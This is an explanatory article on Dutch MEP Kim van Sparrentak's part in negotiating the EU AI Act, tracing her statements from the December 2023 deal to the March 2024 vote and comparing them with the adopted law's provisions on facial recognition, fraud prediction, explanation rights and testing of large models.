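# Kim van Sparrentak on the EU AI Act: the December 2023 deal and the March 2024 vote

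## Van Sparrentak's role and the road to the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, imposes duties on a longer list of risky ones and places no duties on most software. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023, and Parliament adopted the final text on 13 March 2024. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, negotiated the law for the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Greens, regionalists and, in the 2019–2024 term, Pirates.

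Van Sparrentak belongs to GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, and has sat in the European Parliament since 2019, according to her speaker biography, Budapest Forum's *Kim Van Sparrentak*. Her group's profile page, Greens/EFA's *Kim Van Sparrentak*, lists her as the group's coordinator in the internal market committee (IMCO) and a member of the special committee on artificial intelligence.

Van Sparrentak was a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act. A rapporteur leads the work on a law for the whole Parliament, while a shadow rapporteur follows and negotiates it for one political group. Two committees shared the Act, so Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were both rapporteurs. Greens/EFA also had two shadows. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) names van Sparrentak for IMCO and her German colleague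 Sergey Lagodinsky for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). She could influence Parliament's position but had no veto. Greens/EFA held about a tenth of the seats, so she needed support from larger groups to get anything she wanted into the text.

### What the Act regulates, and when

The strictest tier consists of banned practices. According to the summary of the December 2023 deal in eucrim's *AI Act*, these include social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits), systems that manipulate people against their free will, the indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in education. Separate rules ban police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions.

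High-risk systems, the tier below the banned ones, are legal, but their makers must meet requirements such as those on data quality and technical documentation before selling them in the EU. This tier includes certain uses in policing, employment and education. A third tier carries only transparency duties, such as disclosing that a machine produced a picture or text. Most applications fall outside the rules, as Lagodinsky pointed out in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2023).

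During the negotiations, most people called general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, "foundation models". They fit badly into a scheme that sorts AI by use, because one model can serve thousands of uses, so the Act regulates them separately, in two tiers. On the night of the deal, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said that every such model would face transparency requirements, and that powerful models with "systemic" effects across the EU market would face stronger ones. He also announced a new AI Office inside the Commission (Breton, 2023, *Statement by Commissioner Breton*). According to eucrim, fines for banned uses run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

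Parliament and the Council must both agree to an EU law of this kind, and each first settles its own version. The Council did so in December 2022 (National Law Review, *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*, 2023). In Parliament, the two committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, on 11 May 2023 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*), and the full Parliament voted on 14 June. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, and reached the December deal. Lawyers and officials still had to write out the text before the March 2024 vote, and the Council gave its approval that May. The negotiators had agreed that the law should apply two years after it entered into force, with some parts on a different schedule.

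Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* reported that Van Sparrentak was again her group's IMCO shadow rapporteur in early 2026, this time on the AI part of the "omnibus", a proposal to simplify EU digital law.

### The Dutch child benefits scandal

Her case for regulation repeatedly draws on a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out parents who might be defrauding the childcare benefits system. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), republished by the organisation Against Child Trafficking, reports that the system, in operation from 2013, gave each claimant a risk profile. Dual nationality and a low income both raised the risk score. Officials then penalised families on the mere suspicion the score created, often by demanding that they repay years of benefits at once.

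Alexandra van Huffelen, the minister who had handled the aftermath, said more than 25,000 people had been wrongly accused (van Huffelen (2022), in *Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen, 30 maart 2022, Brussel*). Many families fell into poverty, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. In May 2022 its successor admitted that institutional racism in part of the tax administration was the root cause. Van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and 34 other members cited this admission when they asked the Commission what it had done about the case (Rafaela, Semedo and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms*).

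A public authority caused this scandal by using a system on its own citizens, and no company was to blame. Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of the Dutch parliament who had helped to uncover the affair, told Politico that the Commission's proposal gave more guarantees against private firms than against governments. Van Sparrentak agreed that the Act as then drafted would not protect people from a repeat. She wanted users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand and publish the result in an EU register. She also said that fraud prediction and predictive policing based on profiling "should just be banned".

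Her terms in the spring of 2022 explain much of what she later praised and regretted. She still cited the scandal as a reason for the law on the day Parliament adopted it (Greens/EFA (2024)).

### Parliament's position of June 2023

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its position on surveillance was much stricter than the Commission's draft, which restricted police use of live facial recognition but allowed some exceptions. The European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists a ban, with no exceptions, on "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible areas, meaning live recognition of people at a distance by face or other bodily features. "Post" identification, which uses recordings instead, would also be illegal unless police were prosecuting a serious crime and had a judge's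 permission.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tabled an amendment to the full ban that would have let police use the technology to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and pursue serious criminals. Jeroen Lenaers defended it in the debate, arguing that police should have every tool available because most abducted children who are killed die within three hours. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, had argued earlier in the debate that people who want to hide from such systems will find a way, and the innocent will suffer. The amendment failed. In *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, a statement for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Aszódi welcomed the result as effective protection against permanent mass surveillance but regretted that members had not also banned the profiling of migrants as security threats.

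Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models. Providers of generative systems would have to disclose that content came from AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish detailed summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. The models would also have to meet European environmental standards, according to Aszódi. Parliament also wanted an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before anyone used a high-risk system, and a public register of the high-risk systems that authorities use. Van Sparrentak had asked for both after the Dutch scandal.

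Speaking in Dutch in the debate on the eve of the vote, Van Sparrentak asked whether computers should decide who will turn out to be a fraudster or a criminal based on where people live, which sports club they belong to and what their parents do for a living. She said that after a year and a half and hundreds of hours at the negotiating table, she was really proud of the choices Parliament was making. She listed a right to information and explanation, so that nobody would stand empty-handed in front of a computer, and a mandatory human rights test. She also listed legal limits for large models instead of self-regulation, and bans on emotion recognition and on real-time facial recognition in public space.

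On the day itself she talked mostly about models and energy. In the group's press release, she said AI should work for people, society and the planet, "and not for surveillance states or tech capitalism". She credited Parliament with being the first to call for strict and binding rules for models like ChatGPT, and her own group with the provisions on monitoring AI's environmental impact. In the same release, Lagodinsky praised the bans as "a big win for our group". The two divided the subject roughly by committee, though she had made clear in her speech the day before that she wanted the facial recognition ban as well.

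This position was an opening bid, but later disappointment was measured against it. Volpicelli (2023) reported on the day of the vote that diplomats from four large member states had already told Politico a full ban on facial recognition was out of the question. Almost any deal would look like a retreat from the June text, even one that could look like a considerable gain over the Commission's 2021 proposal.

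### The December trilogue

The first serious breakdown was over foundation models. At a technical meeting on 10 November 2023, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked for the planned rules to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). The countries feared the rules would cripple European start-ups such as France's Mistral. France, Germany and Italy then wrote a joint paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023)). They argued that the law should govern the uses of AI, not the technology itself. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*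 adds that the three governments wanted no sanctions at first.

The argument has some merit, because the Act is designed around regulating uses. But following it would have left the firms that build on a model answerable for flaws that only the model's developer could find or fix, and a code without penalties was very close to the self-regulation van Sparrentak had rejected in June.

The last round opened on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators talked for 22 hours, broke off on Thursday, resumed on Friday morning and finished shortly before midnight. Breton put the total at 37 hours. The Dutch trade magazine Computable, which interviewed van Sparrentak afterwards, put it at 38 and reported that some ninety policymakers were involved (*Europarlementariër Kim van Sparrentak (GroenLinks)*).

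Foundation models were the easier half of the negotiations, and the two sides reached a compromise on them by the end of the first session. All models would have to meet some transparency requirements. The riskiest would also face evaluation, cybersecurity requirements and, at Parliament's insistence, a report on energy consumption. The compromise kept codes of conduct as a supplement to the rules.

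Friday went to policing. The German news site netzpolitik.org later published the list of changes that the Council had put on the table, and Henning, in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, set it against Parliament's demands. The distance was large:

| Use of AI | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's list, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public spaces | Ban | Ban for police, except to find victims of certain crimes, to prevent attacks and other grave threats, or to locate suspects and offenders for 19 types of crime |
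| Biometric identification on recordings | Ban, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's permission | No ban; high-risk duties and notice to the supervisory authorities |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban at work and in education only, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | Ban | Ban, unless the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat |
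| Predictive policing | Ban on systems that rely on profiling, location or past offences | Ban on investigating a person solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human check |

The 19 types of crime ranged from terrorism and murder to computer crime and the smuggling of cultural goods. The Council did offer safeguards for live identification. The main one was that police needed a judge's authorisation beforehand, though in an emergency they could seek it up to 48 hours late.

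On national security, governments led by France also wanted a broad exemption for military and defence AI that would cover outside contractors. The Council's list therefore left national security to the member states "regardless of the type of entity" they entrusted with the work. Campaigners thought such an exemption could be used to avoid the whole law. EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), dated the last day of the talks, called blanket national security exemptions a dangerous loophole and urged negotiators not to trade away people's rights.

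Parliament's side was divided at times. Citing reports from the news site Euractiv, Henning writes that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the social democrats, seem to have backed the Council's demands for a time, while Benifei apparently opposed them. García Pérez's party was governing Spain, which chaired the Council at the time. Parliament's negotiators eventually responded with their own list, which restored more bans.

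They reached an oral deal that Friday night. Van Sparrentak told Computable that it would take until at least February to work it out on paper, and she advised companies to hold off on their preparations until then.

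## What she said about the deal and the adopted law

### The reaction of 9 December 2023

Hours after the talks ended, Reuters published *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), a round-up of reactions from politicians, lobbyists, lawyers and campaigners. It includes three sentences from van Sparrentak. It describes her as a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked closely on the draft rules, but does not name her political group. News sites and broadcasters in many countries reprint agency reports, so she was addressing the general public.

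Van Sparrentak said, "Europe chooses its own path and does not follow the Chinese surveillance state." She said the negotiators had restricted the use of such systems after "a huge battle with the EU countries". She added that people in a free and democratic society should be able to walk down the street, or go to a festival or football stadium, without the government constantly following them.

Her whole statement was about government surveillance. She did not mention ChatGPT or the companies that make such models, although negotiators had spent much of their time on them. The only opponents she named were the member states.

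"Restricted" falls short of what Parliament had wanted going into the talks, which was an outright ban on live facial recognition in public spaces. In June she had told the chamber she was proud of that choice. In the Reuters round-up, she did not mention that the negotiators had given up the full ban, but Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for the liberal group Renew Europe, did. Hahn said a complete ban had proved impossible against "the massive headwind from the member states", and that only the German government had called for one. She still claimed to have prevented biometric mass surveillance, so the two negotiators agreed that the deal limited the technology's use.

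Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Reuters that, whatever the victories, "huge flaws" would remain, including loopholes for law enforcement and weak protection for migrants. Van Sparrentak expressed no reservations that day.

### The interview with Computable

Van Sparrentak gave her longest account of the deal in an interview with Computable in the weeks that followed. The magazine's readers work in the Dutch IT industry, and the interview was mostly about what the law would mean for them. The interviewer quoted some of her views directly and paraphrased others.

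Van Sparrentak mainly wanted to reassure companies. Consultancies had begun sending clients detailed interpretations of the deal before anyone had written out the text. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, held that almost all the AI that organisations were developing or introducing was high-risk. Van Sparrentak disagreed. She said that most of the AI software companies would introduce in the coming years would fall outside the high-risk category, so most companies had little or nothing to fear. She had read a report by an American consultancy that she said contained outright untruths, and she said complete charts of what the law would and would not allow were already circulating. She thought the only useful thing companies could do in the meantime was list the AI systems they were using or developing.

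She blamed the alarm on opponents who had invented an image of an EU that "regulates everything to death", and said such criticism came from organisations that consider every rule one too many. She said the law would forbid very little. The interview lists mass facial recognition, predictive policing and "some" biometric identification among the unacceptable uses. She also rejected the claim that the duties on high-risk systems were bureaucratic, arguing that companies themselves benefit when someone properly documents their software, including updates. She said that requiring some thought before a system goes on the market could do no harm.

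Amid these reassurances, she made her sharpest criticism of the law. The magazine reported that the Greens had wanted more rules and had failed mainly because the industry lobby was larger than any before it. She said that the big technology companies should be thoroughly satisfied and that the law was "considerably watered down". It had looked at first as if the law would become stricter, she said, but then the negotiators ran into hard lobbying.

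Her example was the filter on high-risk systems. Before the high-risk duties apply, software goes through what the magazine described as an extensive series of tests to establish whether it can really do harm. Software found harmless is exempt from those duties. Van Sparrentak said that this extra filter would not exist without the industry lobby's efforts, and that it had not been the intention.

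Her reassurance and her complaint are therefore partly about the same thing. A filter that takes software out of the high-risk category leaves fewer companies with duties, so some of her readers had less to fear because the lobby had won. This was true of only some readers because the Act had never imposed duties on most software.

She may have put the point more strongly because "watered down" was a useful thing to tell a business audience that expected a severe law. But in February she spoke about the lobby in angrier terms, and in March she told Parliament that she had wanted a stricter law.

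She was milder about general-purpose models. The strict conditions would apply only to large models with a high risk, and the magazine gave OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. The models of France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha fell into the lower category. Three Dutch professors, Corien Prins, Natali Helberger and José van Dijck, had concluded in the newspaper NRC that most AI models would therefore remain largely unregulated. Van Sparrentak did not object to the distinction. She said the smaller companies' models carry less risk "because they don't have as much reach and can't do as much". If they grew, they would eventually move up to the higher category.

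Computable reported that developers outside Big Tech would still have a duty to notify and would have to be somewhat transparent, use sound data that was not stolen, respect copyright, ensure cybersecurity and carry out testing. The magazine also reported that the compromise would make Mistral and Aleph Alpha liable for their models. That would take some of the burden off firms that build products on such models. Van Sparrentak considered the Act fairly flexible because the EU can update it when the technology requires it.

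She rejected the idea that the law went too far and would hold back innovation. She said that when so many parties have to reach an agreement, imbalances disappear by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier account of the filter, which she said nobody had intended but the lobby obtained anyway.

### Mistral and Microsoft, February 2024

On 26 February 2024, Microsoft announced that it had invested €15 million in Mistral and would soon offer the French firm's models through Azure, its cloud computing platform. The announcement led van Sparrentak to return to the subject of lobbying. Mistral had lobbied behind closed doors for exemptions from the Act, making much the same argument about European start-ups as France had made in the Council.

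Van Sparrentak said, "That story seems to have been a front for American-influenced big tech lobby," in *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*, a Reuters report carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Act had almost collapsed for the sake of "European champions", she said, "and now look. European regulators have been played."

The Dutch-language Computable described her as furious and reported that she had already found Mistral's behaviour odd during the negotiations. The company presented itself in Brussels as a small independent player, yet it lobbied fiercely against rules for large systems such as OpenAI's. She wondered why a "European champion" would stand up for the big American companies. It now looked to her as if Mistral had let the American lobby use it. In her view, the real European champions were companies that design ethical and safe AI.

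She also wrote to the European Commission to ask about the ethics rules that covered both companies' lobbying in Brussels and with the French government. She asked what the Commission was doing to prevent a monopoly in AI, given that Microsoft had already invested billions in OpenAI. The Commission announced that it would look into the Mistral partnership as well.

The evidence for her suspicion was thin at this point. The announcement came eleven weeks after the deal. It showed that Mistral had found an American partner, but not that Mistral had been working on anyone's behalf in 2023, and both companies declined to comment. She allowed for this, using "seems" in her English statement and demanding in the Dutch one that the facts come out quickly. But the partnership weakened an argument she had made to Computable. She had justified lighter duties for Mistral partly by its limited reach,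 which a place on Microsoft's cloud platform could extend.

Benifei, the social democrat rapporteur, responded more positively to the same news. He told RTÉ's readers that it had been good "not to water down our ambition" on the safety of models with systemic risks, despite lobbying that he called legitimate but strong. Van Sparrentak had said that the law was watered down. The two judgements are compatible because he was speaking only about the most powerful models, while she was speaking about the law as a whole.

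### The speech of 12 March 2024

The plenary debate took place the day before the vote. Van Sparrentak spoke in English on behalf of the Greens/EFA group, addressing the members and Commissioner Breton, who was in the chamber. Her speech is in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), the official transcript.

She opened by calling the vote "a revolutionary step". She said members from left to right had bridged their differences and together fought "an unprecedented lobby against rules".

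Turning to the gains, she said the EU was taking the lead worldwide with binding rules for AI, including for ChatGPT. Breton had supported this claim earlier in the debate, when he said Parliament had initiated the framework for general-purpose models and thanked the shadow rapporteurs as well as the rapporteurs for it.

She was particularly proud that the EU had learned from earlier mistakes with AI. She did not name the Dutch child benefits scandal, but her examples fit it closely. She said nobody would ever again be classified as a criminal or fraudster "purely based on a calculation". People would always get an answer to their questions about certain government decisions, instead of just a computer's refusal. A human would always be "in the loop" to protect people's rights and guard against discrimination. She also cited the "clear limits" on unethical technologies: predictive policing,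 facial recognition in public space and "so-called sexuality recognition" (software that claims to detect a person's sexual orientation).

Some of this is narrower than what she had asked for before. In 2022 she had wanted to ban all fraud prediction based on profiling, but the word "purely" would still allow a calculation that an official then takes into account. She now praised limits on live facial recognition, after praising a ban in June 2023. She also left out the mandatory human rights test for high-risk systems, which she had listed in June.

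Other speakers described those limits differently. Hahn, who spoke immediately before her, repeated that Parliament had failed to get member states to accept a ban on real-time biometric surveillance but had secured important legal hurdles to its use. Kateřina Konečná, speaking for The Left, rejected the text because it permits biometric surveillance and because, in her view, it put the profits of the richest ahead of safety. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the far-right Identity and Democracy group was pleased that police could use AI to look for kidnap victims and investigate terrorist threats. Van Sparrentak's phrase was accurate in that police would face conditions, but it did not convey that live facial recognition would remain legal in some cases.

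Near the end she turned to what was missing. "I would have wanted to go even further," she said, and named three things:

- stronger bans, "closing every loophole";
- binding environmental standards;
- compulsory tests for every large language model and image generator, not just the biggest.

She did not say which loopholes she meant or which bans she wanted to strengthen. Her environmental point is clearer. The December deal required companies to report energy consumption for the riskiest models, but a company can comply and still use as much energy as it likes. A binding standard would set requirements that it has to meet.

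In her Computable interview in the winter, she had explained why smaller models deserved lighter duties, but now she demanded testing for all of them. She never commented on the difference. The Mistral affair may have changed her mind. It is at least as likely that she had accepted the two tiers as a compromise, and explained them that way to a business audience, while still preferring the broader duties Parliament had wanted in June.

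"But my fight for this will continue," she said. She ended by thanking the staff, including those of the Commission and the Council, for staying through a 38-hour negotiation that she called "ridiculous".

### The press release of 13 March 2024

After the vote, the group put out a press release with statements from both of its negotiators. Van Sparrentak called the adoption of the Act "a historic milestone" and said that the EU was the first in the world with solid rules for ethical AI. She added that clear rules would lead to a future in which technology serves society and respects fundamental rights and democratic principles.

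In the second paragraph, she said the Act would steer innovation in the right direction and protect people against discrimination, surveillance and AI-generated disinformation. This time she named the child benefits scandal, and promised that people in Europe would "never again stand empty handed against a computer". She said that "we also fought an unprecedented Big Tech lobby against these rules", especially over the largest new models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Their makers would have to test them fully before bringing them to the EU and be more open about how they train them, including what data and how much energy they use.

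In the statement that Greens/EFA published on Wednesday, van Sparrentak did not repeat any of the three wishes she had expressed in the chamber the day before. She did mention the subjects of two of them, but as achievements. On Tuesday she had regretted that mandatory testing covered only the largest models, while in the statement she presented the full testing of those models as good news. She had also regretted the lack of binding environmental standards, but now welcomed the disclosure of energy use. The only reservation in the release, about facial recognition, came from Lagodinsky.

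Two days later the group shortened her statement further. Greens/EFA's *Debriefing of the March 2024 Plenary Session* (2024), a newsletter on the week's votes, reprinted only her first paragraph. This kept her reference to a historic milestone but left out the lobby, the Dutch scandal and the duties for large models. The cut was presumably an editor's decision rather than a change in her opinion. The same newsletter criticised other laws, saying that new vehicle emission standards had failed and that a last-minute agreement had significantly weakened a directive on companies' supply chains.

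### Who won against the lobby

She mentioned the lobby in nearly everything she said after the first day, but her accounts of how it fared differ. In the Computable interview, she said it had won on some points and named one. In February, she said it had "played" the regulators. In the March plenary speech and press release, she said she had fought it and mentioned nothing it had won. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since one can resist a lobby and save most of a law but still lose on the filter. But someone who heard only the March statements would have thought she had simply won.

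On 9 December, van Sparrentak blamed the member states for the battle over surveillance. She hardly criticised them afterwards, apart from the French government's part in the Mistral affair, and she thanked the Council's staff. Other negotiators continued to bring up the dispute. Petar Vitanov, who spoke for the social democrats in the March debate, said that any shortcomings were not due to a lack of fight by Parliament, and that the Council owed citizens something.

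The occasions explain much of this. An interview gives a politician room for detail, and the interviewer can ask what went wrong. On the eve of the vote, she was speaking for her group in the debate on whether to adopt the law, and she still spent part of a short speech on its gaps. A press release on the day of adoption is a place to claim credit. The interview and the speech are better evidence of her considered opinion than the release, and both show that she thought the law was worth having but had wanted a stricter one.

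### National security

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Van Sparrentak did not mention this exclusion in the Reuters reaction, the Computable interview, the plenary speech or the press release.

Two of her remarks come close to the subject. She told Computable that much of the law aims to keep people from misusing AI, and that she was thinking of "state actors" with bad intentions as well as criminals and terrorists. That remark is about hostile or abusive governments, not about whether a member state's own security services should have to obey the Act. In the European Parliament, she said she wanted bans that close "every loophole". She might have had the exclusion in mind, but she was talking about the bans. Unlike an exception to a ban, the exclusion takes an entire area of use outside the law, so the high-risk duties don't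 apply there either.

In her recorded criticism, she mentions loopholes only in general terms. Her silence on this one is weak evidence that she accepted it, because she also did not spell out the exceptions that let police use live facial recognition, even though she had plainly opposed them.

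## How her claims compare with the text of the law

The text that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The EU amended it in July 2026, but *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the wording of the bans van Sparrentak had cited as gains did not change.

### Criminals and fraudsters

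Van Sparrentak promised that nobody would again be classed as a criminal or fraudster "purely based on a calculation". Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing someone's data to evaluate, for example, their behaviour or finances. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

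Her claim about criminals is close to the text, and her "purely" means the same as the article's "solely". Neither word makes clear how much an official has to add before the calculation is no longer the only basis.

The case of fraudsters is harder, because authorities often treat benefits fraud as an administrative matter. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) does not cover predictions of administrative offences or crime forecasts about places rather than people. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. But if they are right, the article would not have covered much of the Dutch child benefits scandal, because the tax authority mostly punished families by demanding their benefits back.

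The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) fits that case better. It forbids rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. One of the Commission's examples is a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud from facts such as a spouse's nationality. The Dutch system used nationality as a factor in its risk scores, so her promise has more support in the law than the crime-prediction article alone would give it.

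Her claim is still broader than the law. A benefits office can use AI to look for fraud if it sticks to relevant data and treats people proportionately. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. In 2022, Van Sparrentak wanted to ban all fraud prediction based on profiling, but the Act regulates most of it instead.

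### The right to an answer

She also told Parliament that people would always get an answer to their questions about certain government decisions. The relevant provision, Article 86, lets someone affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*).

The article goes further than she did by also binding private organisations such as banks and employers. It also covers decisions that a human made with the help of an AI system's output. But "always" is too strong. The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU and national law can make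 exceptions.

An explanation doesn't reverse a decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. According to an opinion article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a similar right for automated decisions.

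### A human in the loop

Her claim that a human would always be "in the loop" rests mainly on Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. Under the regulation signed in June 2024, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*).

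This is oversight of a system and does not require a human decision in every case. If software scores thousands of claims, a caseworker could supervise it without examining each one. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this double check for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

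Article 27 contains a narrower form of the mandatory human rights test that she had praised in June 2023. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. So must companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, but most other private users need not. She had asked in 2022 for every user to publish the result of the assessment. Under the law, public authorities have to register a summary of the findings, but police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public.

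### "Sexuality recognition"

The text supports her well on this point. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their sex life, sexual orientation, race, political opinions, trade union membership or beliefs, so a company cannot sell software in the EU that claims to tell from a face whether someone is gay.

The article doesn't cover guesses based on other data, such as a person's purchases or browsing history. It also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the categorising of biometric data "in the area of law enforcement". That last phrase is vague, and police could try to interpret it broadly.

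### Face recognition at a football stadium

The day after the deal, van Sparrentak said people should be able to go to a football stadium without the government constantly following them. How far the Act protects them from such surveillance depends on who is watching and when.

| | Police scanning faces live | Police searching recordings later | Intelligence service, live or later |
|---|---|---|---|
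| Status | Banned, with exceptions | High-risk, but legal | Outside the Act |
| Permitted purposes | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; locating suspects in listed serious crimes | Any search with a link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person | No limits in the Act |
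| Authorisation | Beforehand; in an emergency, police must request it within 24 hours | Beforehand or within 48 hours; none for the initial identification of a suspect | None under the Act |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 | None |

A stadium counts as a publicly accessible space under Article 3(44), even though fans need a ticket. Police therefore cannot scan the crowd for supporters who are banned from matches. They could look for a murder suspect, because murder is among the 16 types of crime in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, as the Act requires. They may use the system only to confirm the suspect's identity, but it still has to process the faces of everyone who walks past the cameras.

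The country must first have passed a law that allows such use, and police must have completed a fundamental rights assessment and registered the system, though registration can follow later in an emergency. A judge or an independent authority must then find the search necessary and proportionate. These conditions are tighter than the Council's December list, which had 19 types of crime and a 48-hour emergency window. So Parliament won something in the "huge battle" she described, even though it lost its full ban.

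Police cannot avoid the rules by waiting a few minutes. Under the guidelines, a delay becomes significant when the person has probably left the place, so a search at half-time would still count as live. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban also covers bodies acting for the police, such as sport federations. If a club scans faces purely for its own purposes, this ban doesn't apply, but data protection law does.

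Suppose instead that police examine the footage the next day and see a man throwing a flare. Article 26(10) lets them run his face through a database to get a name without asking a judge, because this is an initial identification based on facts directly linked to an offence. If they then want to trace his movements through the other cameras, they need authorisation, but they have 48 hours to request it. The offence need not be serious. Untargeted searches are illegal, and police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a facial match alone. In practice, this still differs greatly from live scanning, because a stadium that records every game builds up a searchable archive of who attended.

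If an intelligence service does either of these things exclusively for national security, Article 2(3) excludes the system from the Act. A system supplied for both intelligence work and ordinary policing stays within the Act. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, a phrase the Council had asked for, so it also covers private contractors. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit what the service can do.

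Van Sparrentak spoke of "the government", which is broader than the police. Her description is fair for live police surveillance, less so for recordings, and wrong for intelligence services if she meant to describe what the Act guarantees.

### Testing the largest models

She promised in her press release that the makers of the largest models would have to test them fully before bringing them to the EU. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

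The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as their capabilities and number of users.

The companies run these tests themselves, and nobody has to approve a model before its release. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold, but this is not an application for a licence. Article 55 doesn't set a date for the tests, but recital 114 in the Act's preamble calls for evaluation before a model first goes on the market. Article 55 also has no equivalent of her word "fully".

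She added that the companies would have to be more open about their training data and energy use. She is right about the data, since Article 53 requires a public summary of the content used for training. The energy figure goes into technical documentation, which the AI Office can request but the public has no right to see.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Under Articles 92 and 93, it can now evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make her claim stronger than it was in March 2024, although the Commission may still not check a model until after its release.

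### What the trilogue did to the filter

Van Sparrentak blamed the industry lobby for the filter on high-risk systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal indeed had no filter and the whole Annex III list was high-risk. But Parliament's position of June 2023 included one, under which a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. The Council's version exempted systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision.

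Under Parliament's text, a company that thought its system harmless had to notify a national authority, which had three months to object. A company that sold a misclassified system before that deadline risked a fine. After the trilogue, Article 6 lets the company make the assessment itself and start selling once it has documented the assessment and registered the system. An authority can ask for the assessment afterwards. These requirements are considerably lighter than the "extensive series of tests" that Computable described.

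The negotiators also set four grounds for exemption. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. They made the filter stricter in one respect, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A Dutch-style system that profiles benefit claimants for risk would therefore not qualify for an exemption.

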